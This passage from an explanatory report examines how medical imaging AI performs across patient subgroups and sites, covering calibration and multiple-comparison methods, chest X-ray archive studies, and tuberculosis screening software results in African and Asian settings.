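Comparing the sum of the scores with the number of ill patients works as a first check for both groups and sites. The most common summary measure, expected calibration error, is a poor choice for comparing groups. It sorts patients into bins by score and averages the absolute differences between each bin's average score and its share of ill patients.

Expected calibration error ignores the sign of the difference between predicted and observed risk, so chance errors can't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of ten patients in a bin a 20% risk, two will be ill on average, but often it will be one or three. The observed rate will differ from 20% by almost 10 percentage points on average. With 1,000 such patients, the average difference is about 1 point. The smaller of two groups will therefore tend to look worse calibrated even when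 the model is equally good for both. Sutariya and Petersen use a corrected version that removes most of this effect, and plot each group's calibration curve with its intervals.

A test on skin images shows why an analysis needs several measures. Accuracy differed significantly between groups, but this seemed to reflect how common malignant lesions were in each group, and AUROC did not differ significantly. Calibration was very poor overall, which neither accuracy nor AUROC would have revealed.

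### Combinations of groups and many comparisons

A model can do well for women and for older patients but badly for older women, so the analyst should also look at combinations. Two sexes, four age bands, three skin types and two scanners already make 48 full combinations. Counting broader groups too, such as "women" or "women imaged on the older scanner", brings the total to (3 × 5 × 4 × 3) − 1 = 179. A test set with 100 ill patients would have, on average, about two in each full combination.

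Sutariya and Petersen let the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. To avoid testing every pair of groups, they compare each group with patients who differ from it on every attribute. For example, they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This leaves out men under 25 and women aged 25 or over, so it can't show whether a gap comes from sex, age or the combination. An analyst who finds a gap this way should check the other two groups before explaining it.

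If a model works equally well for everyone and an analyst makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Several corrections exist, and they differ in strictness. Take five comparisons with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.200:

- The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and accepts only p-values below 0.01, which leaves one finding.
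- The Holm correction, which Sutariya and Petersen use, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. It leaves three findings.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Lotfinia and colleagues use, aims to keep the expected share of false findings among those reported below 5%. It leaves four.

For a safety check, the less strict method may be better, because a false alarm leads to some extra investigation, while a missed gap may harm patients. A manufacturer that wants to advertise a difference should meet the stricter standard.

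Reporting only the best and worst groups creates a related problem, because the difference between them is always positive, even if the model works equally well for all groups. Lotfinia and colleagues estimated how large this difference would be by chance. They resampled patients with replacement 1,000 times and measured how far each group's result moved from its original value. In the Boston data, chance alone would produce a typical AUROC difference of 0.046 between the best and worst racial groups, compared with a typical observed difference of 0.060.

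### Separating sites from patients

A gap between groups in a pooled dataset may come from differences between hospitals. In Lotfinia and colleagues' test data, all the Hispanic patients came from Boston and 77% of the Asian patients came from Stanford. With both hospitals combined, the groups with the most and fewest false alarms typically differed by 21 per 100 negative X-rays. The difference was 12 within Boston and 6 within Stanford. Much of the racial gap therefore came from differences between the hospitals, which could include their equipment, patients or labels. Software extracted both hospitals' labels from reports, so labelling errors could explain some of the remaining gap.

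The results for AUROC are less clear. In the pooled data, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap, but none did within either hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues take this as a sign that pooled gaps can reflect differences between hospitals. At Stanford, the typical gap fell to about the size expected by chance. In Boston, it was 0.060, almost the same as the pooled 0.059. It was no longer significant there, at least partly because a single hospital has fewer patients, and a typical gap would have had to exceed about 0.08 to be detectable. Lotfinia and colleagues caution that a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equal performance.

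Age can distort a comparison in the same way. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays in the Medicare group (the US public insurance programme mainly for older people) but 28% in the Medicaid group (the programme for people on low incomes). When the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, 116 of the 117 models had a significant gap in false alarms between insurance groups. The number of models with a significant gap fell to 18 when they also compared only patients in the same age band.

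Comparing similar cases within separate bands works until the bands contain too few patients. The alternative is reweighting, which gives some patients more weight so that two sites have the same mix of cases. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using it alongside the ordinary comparison. Suppose a model finds 95% of late disease and 70% of early disease wherever it is used, and each of two clinics has 100 ill patients.

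| | First clinic | Second clinic | Second clinic, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late disease found | 76 of 80 | 38 of 40 | 76 of 80 |
| Early disease found | 14 of 20 | 42 of 60 | 14 of 20 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 90% |

To match the first clinic's mix, each patient with late disease in the second clinic counts twice, and each patient with early disease counts as a third. The gap disappears, so the difference in stage explains all of it. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 100 reweighted patients provide only about as much information as 60 ordinary ones.

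Reweighting also requires accurate records of disease stage, which are less likely where specialists and scanners are scarce. If the second clinic often records early disease as late, the model will seem to miss more late disease there, and part of the gap will remain.

Even a correct calculation doesn't show that the two clinics' patients are equally well served. The model still misses 20 of the second clinic's 100 ill patients, so the hospital needs the unadjusted figure too. The first clinic's 90% sensitivity may be partly a result of poor access to care, if it sees so much late disease because its patients live far away or can't afford to come sooner. If access improved and only 40% of its patients arrived with late disease, the model's sensitivity there would fall to 80%, although the patients would be better off.

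## What subgroup studies of patient image archives have found

Most studies of performance gaps in medical imaging use a few public archives of chest X-rays, which are large and record age and sex for at least some patients. These studies consistently find that a model with one operating threshold for everyone misses more disease in some groups than in others, but they differ on how much of this gap the model itself causes.

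### The 2021 underdiagnosis study

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 separately, and on all three combined (707,626 images). Each model learned to predict individual diseases and "no finding", the label for an X-ray that shows none of them. The underdiagnosis rate was the share of X-rays with a finding that the model wrongly labelled "no finding".

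In MIMIC-CXR, models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. It was higher for Hispanic women than for white women, and highest for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. In ChestX-ray14, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. That archive has few patients over 80, and it comes from a research hospital in Maryland that admits only people with an illness its doctors are studying.

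The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that the models were therefore selectively labeling these patients as healthy, because a model that was just less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds. But the same pattern appears whenever a model's scores are lower overall for one group and all groups share a threshold.

Which group seems worse off also depends on the measure used. Among patients the models labelled healthy, the share who were actually ill tended to be lower for women and younger people, the reverse of the main result. Suppose a model is used on 1,000 young patients, of whom 200 are ill, and 1,000 old patients, of whom 800 are ill. It misses 60 of the ill young patients (30%) and 120 of the ill old ones (15%). It correctly labels 680 young patients and 120 old ones as healthy. Only 8% of the young patients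 labelled healthy are therefore ill, compared with half of the old ones, so a healthy result is more reliable for young patients even though the model misses ill young patients at twice the rate.

### Balancing the test patients

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined how much of the racial gap came from differences between the patients. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of Black patients' X-rays were labelled "no finding", compared with 29% of white patients', and in both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert the Black patients were younger on average. The researchers drew new test sets from the same patients in which the racial groups had the same size and disease prevalence, and similar ages. They used a threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 20% for each label.

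| | White, original | Black, original | White, balanced | Black, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis rate, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Underdiagnosis rate, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity for fluid around the lung, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |
| Sensitivity for fluid around the lung, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |

Balancing the test set removed most of the gap in underdiagnosis. Changing the training data made little difference. On the Boston test images, the underdiagnosis rate for Black patients was 25% whether the model was trained on data from Boston or Stanford patients. Glocker and colleagues suggest that the make-up of the test set caused these gaps, rather than a bias learned in training. But the two archives could share a bias, since the same software labelled both.

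The gap for fluid around the lung remained after balancing. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting this fluid in Black patients, but only the Stanford data clearly support this. In those data, the AUROC after balancing was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients. In the Boston data, it was 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for white patients, and Black patients had fewer false alarms (16% against 22%). A shared threshold that was too high for Black patients could explain the Boston gap.

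The balanced test sets reuse the same patients, so the published confidence intervals are too narrow. For Black patients at Stanford, the interval for correctly recognising a normal X-ray shrank from 80–88% to 80–82%, although the researchers added no new patients.

### Models that learn from reports

Developers can train a model on X-rays and their written reports without labeling each disease separately. CheXzero, for example, was trained on MIMIC-CXR. To detect pneumonia, it compares how well an image fits the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". This approach could help where expert labels are scarce, if it works for all patient populations.

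*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested CheXzero on five archives: the three American ones, PadChest from Spain and VinDr-CXR from Vietnam. On 666 CheXpert images labelled by radiologists, CheXzero had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94 for three findings, performing about as well as three radiologists or better. But its sensitivity differed more between groups than the radiologists' did, by sex, age and race. The difference was especially large between white men and Black women.

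The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for these comparisons. These values probably come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the same images as independent observations, so they greatly overstate the certainty. About 5% of CheXpert's images are of Black patients. If the test set has the same mix, it contains about 36 images of Black patients and fewer than 20 of Black women, and only some of those show the disease in question. The gap could change considerably if just a few of these images were read differently.

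The Spanish results have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues tested 48 findings on 39,053 PadChest images that doctors had labelled by hand. The gap between men and women exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 findings. It was largest for multiple nodules, at 24.1 points, with a published 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed multiple nodules, so if half were of women, the interval should extend at least 12 points either way. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 points between the sexes for a finding with about 100 cases if the model missed 30% of them.

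Age gaps were larger. They exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings, and chance is less likely to explain so many. For tracheostomy tubes, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was 100 points, meaning the model found every tube in one group and none in the other. Such a result is much more likely if one group had very few cases.

The results on MIMIC-CXR are more reliable because the archive is large. CheXzero had higher underdiagnosis rates for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40, much as the 2021 models did. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

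Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional model trained on labels. CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR but generally larger ones on the other four archives. CheXzero learns from radiology reports, which saves labelling work but leaves it dependent on what radiologists chose to write down.

### Rare findings in Vietnam and the United States

A disease that is rare overall may have only a few cases in a particular subgroup. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on VinDr-CXR and MIMIC-CXR and measured how many cases of the rarest findings they missed. The Vietnamese test set had 56 cases of five rare findings, and the American test set had 2,889 cases of 13 rare findings.

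The usual thresholds maximised F1, a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The researchers then lowered the thresholds for the rare findings to raise sensitivity in the worst-served group, while requiring that at least 5% or 10% of flags be correct in the tuning data. They did not retrain the model, so its scores and AUROC stayed the same.

| | Usual threshold | At least 10% correct | At least 5% correct |
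|---|---|---|---|
| US: rare findings missed | 86.6% | 81.1% | 74.1% |
| US: flags per 100 X-ray studies | 6.4 | 7.1 | 19.3 |
| Vietnam: rare findings missed | 47.1% | 31.3% | 26.9% |
| Vietnam: flags per 100 X-ray studies | 4.9 | 18.2 | 38.9 |

In the American data, the first reduction in missed findings added almost no flags, but the second nearly tripled the number of flags. A hospital with few radiologists might not be able to check 19 flags per 100 studies, most of them false. Even with that many flags, the model would miss about three-quarters of rare findings.

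In the American data, the lowest thresholds helped the worst-served groups less than patients on average. The share of rare findings missed fell by 12.5 points overall but only 6.5 points in the worst-served racial group, from 94.5% to 88.0%. The gap between that group and the average therefore grew from 8 to 14 points. In the Vietnamese data, the worst-served groups gained more than the average. The share missed fell by 20 points overall, 35 points in the worst-served sex and 50 points in the worst-served age group.

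The Vietnamese figures are much less certain. Sex was missing for about half of the test images and age for 69%. The figures also average the five findings equally, and one of them, a partly collapsed lung, had only three cases, so a single patient can change the average by almost 7 points. The American test set is large enough to avoid this problem, but software extracted MIMIC-CXR's labels from reports, so some of the "missed" patients may not have had the finding.

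### Whether recognising a patient's group causes the gap

Models that detect disease often also contain demographic information about the patient. Yang and colleagues identified Black patients from CheXzero's internal representation with an AUROC of 0.78, while three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, did little better than guessing. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found information about age, race and sex in models for chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. One of the paper's headings is "Algorithmic encoding of attributes leads to fairness gaps", which is a common view.

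Being able to predict race from a model's features doesn't show that the model uses race to detect disease. Glocker and colleagues took a network trained only on everyday photographs and trained a new last layer to predict race from chest X-rays. It predicted race with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79, about as well as a network trained to detect disease. Even a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. X-rays contain information about race, and almost any large network will preserve some of it.

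A better test is to remove the demographic information and see whether the diagnostic gap changes. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, did this with CheXpert. They mainly studied privacy, testing whether a model that encodes a patient's demographics more strongly also makes it easier to discover that the patient was in its training data. On CheXpert, all 72 correlations they tested were close to zero. This doesn't show that encoding is unrelated to diagnostic gaps, which they examined separately.

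Researchers removed the information about age, sex and race that a linear classifier could extract from the representations of two existing networks. They then compared underdiagnosis in patients under 40 with underdiagnosis in the largest age group.

| Gap in underdiagnosis rate | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40, BiomedCLIP | 16.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Under 40, RAD-DINO | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
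| Black compared with white, BiomedCLIP | 9.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Black compared with white, RAD-DINO | 10.6 points | 9.6 points |

The age gap shrank in both networks, but AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. The change in the racial gap for BiomedCLIP could be due to chance. The underdiagnosis rate for patients over 80 went from slightly below that of the largest group to slightly above it. These results come from only three training runs per network. More complex classifiers could still identify sex almost perfectly in RAD-DINO after the removal.

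Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, reached a different result on MIMIC-CXR. Across six networks, a simple classifier could distinguish Black from white patients with an average AUROC of 0.83, but removing this information lowered the AUROC for detecting disease by only 0.0015. The gap between the best and worst of four racial groups barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. Heart failure was harder to recognise (AUROC 0.774), but removing information about it lowered the AUROC for detecting disease by 0.018, the most of any attribute. This seemed to be due to heart failure's close association with the findings rather than how clearly the networks encoded it.

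The two studies can both be right because they measured different gaps. Askari and Golnari measured underdiagnosis at a threshold, while Kim and colleagues tested whether removing demographic information narrowed AUROC gaps. Suppose a model gives all young patients lower scores because disease is less common among them. Removing the information about age raises their scores, so more of those who are ill reach the shared threshold and the group's underdiagnosis rate falls. AUROC within the group hardly changes, because the young patients keep much the same order. The clearest change in the first study also concerned age, which is more closely related to most chest diseases than race is.

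The racial gap that Kim and colleagues measured may also have had little room to shrink. Chance inflates the measured gap between the best and worst groups, especially when groups are small, and here a group needed only 30 images to be included. The four groups had nearly equal AUROCs when averaged over all findings, from 0.752 to 0.767. Much of the gap may therefore have come from different groups doing best on different findings, partly by chance.

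Together, these experiments suggest that age information can contribute to underdiagnosis of younger patients at a shared threshold. They give little reason to think that encoding race, by itself, explains the racial gaps. They also do not show that removing age information benefits young patients overall, because Askari and Golnari analysed only missed disease, and higher scores for young patients would probably also produce more false alarms.

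### Groups found by clustering

All of these studies use groups defined by recorded attributes. Bissoto and colleagues instead used software to cluster X-rays into 15 groups, based on image features from a general-purpose network and on the scores of the model being tested. This was the model for enlarged hearts that had a sensitivity of 46% to 48% in women and men. Its sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the 15 groups, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded attributes.

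Much of this difference follows from using the model's scores to form the groups. In the extreme case, one group contains all patients with a score above 0.5 and the other contains everyone else. With a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity is then 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, however good the model is.

The two most extreme clusters look much like this. In one, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 2%, so the model flagged almost everyone. Judging from the published figures, about 61% of these X-rays showed an enlarged heart. If the only information available is that each patient in a group has a 61% chance of disease, flagging all of them is the correct decision at a threshold of 0.5 and will be right 61% of the time, which was this cluster's accuracy. In the other cluster, sensitivity was 10% and specificity 95%, and only about 8% of X-rays showed an enlarged heart. Few patients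 in such a group should score above 0.5, so even a well-calibrated model would miss most of those with the disease.

AUROC varied much less, from 0.67 to 0.89 across clusters and from 0.82 to 0.91 across recorded groups. Only the cluster in which the model flagged almost everyone differed significantly from the other patients. Its AUROC of 0.67 is low partly because the clustering used the model's scores, and patients with similar scores are harder to rank. Comparing calibration across the clusters, or leaving the scores out of the clustering, would be a fairer test.

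Clustering can still find problems that nobody recorded. When Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to the X-rays and made them more common in ill patients, the software separated the images by their combination of marks without using any labels for the marks. In the real data, one cluster contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that cluster raised its average of sensitivity and specificity for patients with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers, so the improvement could be due to chance.

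Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients from clusters with many errors to a specialist. Where there is no specialist, a visiting expert could at least use the clusters to decide which images to re-read first.

### What the archives leave out

Software extracted most of the labels in these studies from reports. The five archives in Yang and colleagues' study contain about 859,000 images, of which about 45,000 (5%) have labels from doctors who looked at the image in order to label it. Software makes many mistakes in labelling the rest, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned in 2021 that nobody had checked whether it makes more mistakes for some groups than for others.

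Correctly extracted labels can also hide a performance gap if the hospital's radiologists overlooked more disease in one group and the model learned to make the same mistakes. Carefully re-reading the X-rays would correct some of these labels, but it can't reveal disease that is invisible on an X-ray.

Biopsies can provide better labels for skin lesions and tumours, but testing only some patients can still hide a performance gap between groups. If a cancer is harder to recognise on dark skin, some patients with dark skin will never have the biopsy that would put them in the archive. A comparison that uses only confirmed cases could then underestimate the gap.

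The patients also come from very few places. Four of the five archives come from American and Spanish centres, and the fifth, VinDr-CXR, comes from two major hospitals in Hanoi. Only the Boston and Stanford archives record race, so all the racial gaps described here were measured in patients at those two centres. None of the five archives includes patients from Africa or South Asia, or from small clinics where a general clinician reads the X-rays. A model's sensitivity for Black patients in Boston is a poor guide to its sensitivity in Botswana, where the diseases, scanners and reasons for taking an X-ray differ.

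An archive also can't show what would happen if the same patient belonged to another group. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested this with written and image-based versions of 286 quiz cases, changing only the patient's stated race and sex. Of ten significant drops in accuracy, four affected Black patients. The paper calls this disproportionate, but if the drops fell at random across the four racial groups, a given group would have four or more of them about 22% of the time. The design separates the effect of stated race from differences in disease, age and hospital. It can't do this for an X-ray model that infers race from the image, because researchers can't change a patient's race while leaving the rest of the X-ray unchanged.

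## How systems perform in new hospitals and countries and in routine use

External validation tests a model on patients from a site that supplied none of its training data. This is a harder test than those in most archive studies. Routine use is harder still, because performance also depends on cameras, internet connections and what staff do with the output.

### Systems that clinics already use

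Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, searched 296,499 articles published up to January 2024 for studies of AI systems that had regulatory approval or were in clinical use. Software and manual checks narrowed these to 510, of which 171 gave enough detail about patients and performance. Of the 164 studies with patients from a single country, 62.2% came from high-income countries, 32.9% from upper-middle-income countries and 4.9% (about eight studies) from lower-middle-income countries. None came from a low-income country.

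The review compares the accuracy of AI and clinicians on the same cases:

| Studies | AI | Clinicians | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.7% | 77.8% | < .001 |
| In the country or city where developers built the system | 82.9% | 77.3% | < .001 |
| In other countries or cities | 74.1% | 76.3% | .45 |
| In lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | .48 |
| Black and multiracial patients | 79.7% | 79.2% | .93 |

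Chen and colleagues describe a "performance parity paradox", in which AI loses its advantage in under-represented populations but still does about as well as clinicians. There are too few data to show that it does as well as clinicians. With at most eight studies from lower-middle-income countries, a P-value of .48 implies a 95% interval from about 23 points worse than clinicians to 12 points better. For systems used outside the setting where they were developed, the interval runs from about 8 points worse to 3.5 points better. To establish parity, researchers would have to set the largest acceptable shortfall in advance, say 3 points, and then show that the interval rules out a larger one.

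There is stronger evidence that AI lost its advantage over clinicians in new settings. It was 5.6 points ahead of them in its original settings and 2.2 points behind them elsewhere. Judging from the published P-values, chance alone would produce a change this large about 2% of the time or less. But the two sets of studies also covered different diseases and AI systems, which may explain part of the change.

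The racial comparison is weaker because when a study didn't report race, Chen and colleagues inferred it from the country by matching World Health Organization (WHO) regions to US census categories. WHO's Western Pacific region includes both China and Australia, and its Americas region includes both Haiti and Canada. Any single category would be wrong for many people in either region, and the comparison of racial groups becomes partly a comparison of countries.

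Chen and colleagues also warn that overwork and poor equipment may lower clinicians' scores in poorer places, so an AI system could match them without performing well. The concern is reasonable, but in their own data clinicians scored higher in lower-middle-income countries (82.2%) than in richer ones (77.5%), probably because the few studies from lower-middle-income countries covered easier cases. An average over so many diseases can't settle the question, and studies of a single disease are more informative.

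### Tuberculosis in Lusaka

Tuberculosis is a good test case because a laboratory can check sputum for the bacterium, so the reference standard doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. WHO has recommended software for tuberculosis screening since 2021. In 2025 it approved six products for people aged 15 and over, according to the European AIDS Treatment Group's notice *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). A common target is a sensitivity of at least 90% with a specificity of at least 70%.

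In *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) ran the Chinese product InferRead DR Chest on 1,890 X-rays. They chose an operating threshold of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, to reach 90% sensitivity overall.

| Patients | With tuberculosis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
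| All | 289 | 90.3% | 39.2% |
| No earlier tuberculosis | 230 | 90.0% | 45.9% |
| Earlier tuberculosis | 58 | 91.4% | 18.9% |
| HIV-negative | 153 | 91.5% | 40.2% |
| HIV-positive | 117 | 88.9% | 36.6% |
| Women | 75 | 85.3% | 47.9% |
| Men | 214 | 92.1% | 33.6% |
| Aged 15–24 | 35 | 85.7% | 60.5% |
| Aged 55 or over | 19 | 84.2% | 34.3% |

The largest gap was for people who had previously had tuberculosis. The software flagged about 370 of these 449 patients, so it saved few of them a sputum test. The AUROC was also lower for this group, at 0.71 compared with 0.81 for all patients, so changing the threshold would not solve the problem.

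The software's AUROC was almost the same for women (0.81) and men (0.80), and Somwe and colleagues conclude that it is equally effective for both. At the threshold they chose, however, it missed 15% of the women with tuberculosis and 8% of the men. Chance could explain this difference in sensitivity, but a study in five countries, described below, found a similar one.

The overall specificity of 39% is partly due to who was in the study. Nine in ten of these patients had symptoms such as a cough, and all had given sputum, which the programme mostly collected from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. Many of those without tuberculosis probably had another lung disease. The same software would falsely flag a smaller share of healthy people.

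### One product in Uganda and Mozambique

Two studies of another product, qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai, show how much performance depends on the patients. Both used the manufacturer's default threshold of 0.5, but different versions of the software.

For *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people in Uganda, many of them passers-by at markets and transport hubs. They estimated a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8%. A threshold of 0.1 would have raised sensitivity to 89.9% and lowered specificity to 83.6%.

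The programme didn't ask for sputum from the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1, so these figures depend on how many of them Sung and colleagues assumed were ill. Their main assumption was 0.1%, based on another Ugandan study, which implies about 44 missed cases. If the true share was 0.3%, the estimated national rate, there were about 132. Because the programme found only 382 cases in all, the higher rate would lower sensitivity at the default threshold from 79.1% to 65.6%. This is an example of label selection, because whether someone had a sputum test depended on the model's own score.

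The same score also corresponded to different risks of tuberculosis in different groups. About 2% of men aged 15 to 39 with a score of 0.47 had tuberculosis. Among women aged 40 or over, the risk reached that level only at a score of 0.89, partly because tuberculosis was less common in women and other lung abnormalities were more common in older people.

*Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, for people with advanced HIV disease, whose immune systems are badly damaged. Of 238 patients with a software reading, 116 had a recorded diagnosis of tuberculosis. At its default threshold, the software flagged only half of them (58), with a specificity of 92%.

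Wrong labels don't seem to be the main reason for this result, although clinicians had made most of these diagnoses without laboratory confirmation. Among the 24 patients with a confirmed infection, the software flagged 13, or 54% (95% interval 35% to 72%), which is close to the overall figure. The clinicians had also looked at the X-rays when deciding who had tuberculosis. If anything, that would make the software look better, since patients with a visibly abnormal X-ray were more likely to be diagnosed.

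A lower threshold would help only some of the missed patients. Fifteen of the 58 had X-rays that the software classified as abnormal but not suggestive of tuberculosis. Counting all such X-rays as positive would raise sensitivity to 63% and lower specificity to 82%. The other 43 had X-rays that the software classified as normal, a group with an average score of 0.07. Ruano Camps and colleagues note that the X-ray may look entirely normal in advanced HIV disease. Some of these patients therefore need a different test, such as a urine test for tuberculosis, however many labelled X-rays are available.

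Only 49% of the clinic's 487 new patients got a software reading, because of a poorly connected system and a lack of dedicated staff. The clinic diagnosed tuberculosis in 49% of the patients with a reading and 14% of those without one. The difference may be because staff sent patients they suspected of having tuberculosis for an X-ray, or because some patients without a reading had tuberculosis that nobody found. In the second case, the harm is larger than the software's sensitivity implies, since sensitivity counts only patients the software examined.

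### Results by country and by HIV status

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort*, Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues (2024) used one protocol to test 1,392 adults in the Philippines, Vietnam, Uganda, South Africa and India. All had coughed for at least two weeks, and 303 had tuberculosis. The Dutch product CAD4TB reached a specificity of 70.3% at 90% sensitivity.

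The published results by country are for CAD4TB combined with a blood test, counting patients as positive if either test was positive. With the same thresholds in every country, sensitivity ranged from 62% in the Philippines (18 of 29 patients) to 100% in India (23 of 23). The numbers are small, but the intervals (42–79% and 85–100%) don't overlap.

Milder disease may explain some of the gap. In the Philippines, 7 of the 29 patients had tuberculosis that the rapid sputum test missed and only a culture could detect, compared with 1 of 23 in India. Such patients usually have fewer bacteria. Old equipment is a less likely explanation. Uganda's sensitivity was not the lowest, even though 91% of its X-rays were scanned analogue films and the other four countries used only digital X-rays.

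The combined test detected tuberculosis in 81% of women and 94% of men who had it, a pattern similar to that in Lusaka. Sensitivity was almost the same in people with HIV (89.5%) and without it (90.2%). This fits the Maputo result, because most of the people with HIV in Crowder and colleagues' study had less severe immune damage. The median count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, was 378 per microlitre, compared with 211 in the Maputo clinic. An "HIV-positive" subgroup can therefore include both people whose X-rays look quite typical of tuberculosis and people whose X-rays show no sign of it.

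*Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a review, also reports results from places with very different HIV rates. In Karachi, where 99.5% of participants were HIV-negative, an older version of CAD4TB had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 69%. In Lesotho and South Africa, where 48% were HIV-positive, a newer version had a specificity of 68% at about 90% sensitivity. Improvements in the newer version may have offset the harder cases. Such comparisons are rough, and WHO could not pool accuracy across products or evaluations because of methodological problems, as its *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains.

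### Which of these gaps come from too few labels

Scars from earlier tuberculosis can look like active disease. *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays*, the report of the study in Lesotho and South Africa, attributes CAD4TB's lower AUROC in people with earlier tuberculosis to this scarring. If that explanation is right, the gap comes mainly from the disease itself. Developers could still train a model on more X-rays of scarred lungs paired with sputum results, but nobody knows how much of the gap would remain.

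Comparing products on similar patients can show whether the software is part of the problem. Somwe and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.85 for CAD4TB and qXR, but 0.81 for InferRead, in the same Zambian population. *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV* describes a study in which HIV lowered the sensitivity of CAD4TB and qXR by about 13 points but didn't significantly lower the sensitivity of a third product, Lunit. If the X-rays of people with HIV lacked the necessary information, all three products should have done worse. However, the non-significant result doesn't rule out a real drop for Lunit.

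Children provide the clearest evidence that a lack of labelled cases can cause a performance gap. They account for about 3% or less of the images in each of the four large public collections of chest X-rays, according to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*. *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray* tested CAD4TB, which was built for adults, on South African children under 13. Its AUROC was 0.58, little better than chance. After further training on 445 of the children's X-rays, which a panel of experts had labelled, its AUROC rose to 0.72 on the 80 X-rays kept for testing.

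With so few test images, either figure could be wrong by about 0.1. The same panel labelled both the training and test X-rays, so the software may partly have learned the panel's habits. However, *Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis* reports that the retrained software had a higher AUROC, 0.78, when the researchers counted only confirmed cases. That would be surprising if the software had learned only to imitate the panel.

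Even 0.78 is well below what the best products achieve in adults. Tuberculosis in children is harder to see on an X-ray and harder to confirm, which makes the reference standard uncertain. In the study that reports these figures, CAD4TB's sensitivity was 34% among all children diagnosed with tuberculosis and 52% among those with laboratory confirmation, at almost identical thresholds and specificity. It also cites a study of Gambian children that found a sensitivity of 19% and a specificity of 99%. Specificity that high leaves room to lower the threshold, so the Gambian result alone doesn't show that the software can't recognise the disease.

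South African clinicians and Dutch engineers built CAD4Kids to detect pneumonia on children's chest X-rays. At a large South African hospital, it had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%. If 10 of every 100 children X-rayed had pneumonia, it would flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag 18 of the others. Although it was built for this country and age group, its performance varied with demographic factors and with whether a child had been exposed to HIV.

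The way staff take an X-ray can affect a model's performance as much as the patient's age. The paediatric review describes tests of MedGemma, a general-purpose model from Google that reads images and writes text. The model found an object stuck in a child's gullet on an upright X-ray but missed it when the child was lying down and slightly turned. This is only one case, but the patient and the diagnosis were the same both times, so the change in position is the likely cause of the miss.

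### Diabetic retinopathy across Africa and Asia

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, affects roughly one in three people with diabetes. Screening programmes photograph the retina and refer patients whose disease needs a specialist. The first well-known deep-learning system for this task had plenty of expert labels. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that Google researchers trained it on more than 128,000 images graded by ophthalmologists, and that in 2016 it exceeded 96% sensitivity and 93% specificity on two separate test sets.

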